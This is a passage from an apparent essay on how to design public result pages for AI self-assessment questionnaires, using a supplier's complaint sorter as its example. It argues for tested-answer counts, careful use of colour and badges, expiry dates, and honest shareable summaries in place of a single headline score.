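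The original score counts all 52 "yes" answers equally, although only four have passed a test. If the engineer picked the five answers at random from the 18 with documents, one failure in five means that from 7 to 17 of those 18 answers could be correct, at the 95% confidence level. The tests provide very little information about the 34 answers without documents, which are probably less reliable.

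The page also avoids the word "ready", because whether the sorter is ready depends on its use. A slow off switch hardly matters in a trial where staff read everything, but it would matter a lot if the sorter could close complaints without anyone seeing them.

Larch shouldn't turn this page into a declaration of conformity, since it answered no to six questions and hadn't checked two others. But once it has fixed and properly tested the off switch, it could declare that the sorter stops within one minute. That declaration would be more useful to a customer than a rise in the score from 87 to 88.

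In experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, longer labels increased trust, so some readers may take a page with eleven rows as a sign of rigour. Larch should therefore put the lack of an outside check and the failed test near the top, so that readers see them before the amount of detail impresses them.

### Badges, colours, totals and expiry dates

Most decisions about the look of a result page still rest on judgement.

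| Part of the page | Recommendation | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Say what a stronger assessment would have included | Yes, in assurance reports, where it helped readers tell the levels apart |
| Uncertainty | Give counts and a range | Partly. In news and official statistics, it cost little trust, but its effect on decisions is unknown |
| Badge | Show none for an unchecked self-assessment | Untested, though several experiments found that badges increase trust |
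| Colour | Keep green for answers that passed a test | Untested |
| Total | Don't add up answers that rest on different evidence | Untested |
| Expiry | Show the date beside the result, and remove the result after that date | Untested |
| Shareable summary | Put the evidence and expiry date in the same image as the result | Untested |

Colour can mislead people even when every word on the page is accurate. The European Commission warns that green backgrounds or pictures of leaves can imply an environmental benefit, depending on the context. A green circle around "52 yes" could suggest that somebody approved the answers. Larch could show untested answers in grey and use green only for the four that held up when tested. It should also write "tested" beside those four, because some readers can't distinguish the colours.

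Instead of a total score, a buyer could compare how many of each supplier's answers someone tested and how many of those held up. A supplier that passed 4 of 5 tests would then look different from one that passed 24 of 30, even though both passed 80%. These two numbers are more informative than the total, although a buyer with forty suppliers will object to losing it because it is the quickest way to compare them. The buyer should choose which answers to test, because otherwise suppliers will submit their easiest ones.

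Expiry dates are hard to enforce because anyone can keep a screenshot. If the tool's publisher hosts the result on its own website, it can replace an expired result with a notice. A screenshot in a sales presentation won't update, so the date has to be large enough to read there. Six months is only a guess at a suitable period for Larch. A company that changes its model every few weeks needs a shorter one.

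Qualifications probably disappear most often in the summaries that people share. Under the EU's rules on environmental claims, a company that makes a vague claim such as "climate-friendly packaging" generally has to explain it clearly on the same medium or show officially recognised excellent performance. The Commission's guidance adds that if there is no space for the explanation, the company should generally not make the claim. A self-assessment tool could apply the same rule to its "share" button. For Larch, it could produce an image with the text "Self-assessed: 52 of 60 yes, 5 tested, 4 held. Expires 16 May 2027." This text fits in a social media post and has no overall score, such as "87/100", that someone could share without the rest.

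### If caveats deter people or nobody reads them

The publisher of a tool might object that companies will abandon it if two days' work gets them only a page about their weaknesses. This is a serious objection, because a questionnaire is useless if companies don't fill it in. Research suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust less than companies fear, at least when the uncertainty is expressed in numbers. But a supplier doesn't compete only on trust. If a rival displays a badge and Larch doesn't, some customers will choose the rival.

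The publisher can reduce that cost by separating the tool's private and public uses. Larch's managers could get a full private report with advice on each weak answer, which is the main benefit of a self-assessment. The public page would appear only if Larch chose to share it. Large buyers could also ask every supplier for the same kind of page, so that honest companies wouldn't look worse merely because they shared theirs. A publisher that depends on fees from the companies it scores will find this harder than a government would, since those companies may prefer a more flattering tool.

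Many people don't read caveats, and the experiments with MBA students and the flattering chatbot give little reason to think that longer ones would help. It is better to change the result than to add another paragraph beneath it. A reader who looks at Larch's page for five seconds and remembers only "5 tested, 4 held" has a roughly accurate impression, which "87, Ready" would not give them even with a good disclaimer.

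A publisher could test the new page fairly cheaply by randomly showing buyers either the green score or the plain page, then asking whether they would sign the contract, start a trial or ask for more evidence. If half of those who saw the score would sign, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 35% among those who saw the plain page. The publisher should test both a strong and a weak product, because a page that makes buyers equally wary of both has only made them more suspicious. The page is helping them decide if they would still sign for the strong product but hesitate over the weak one.
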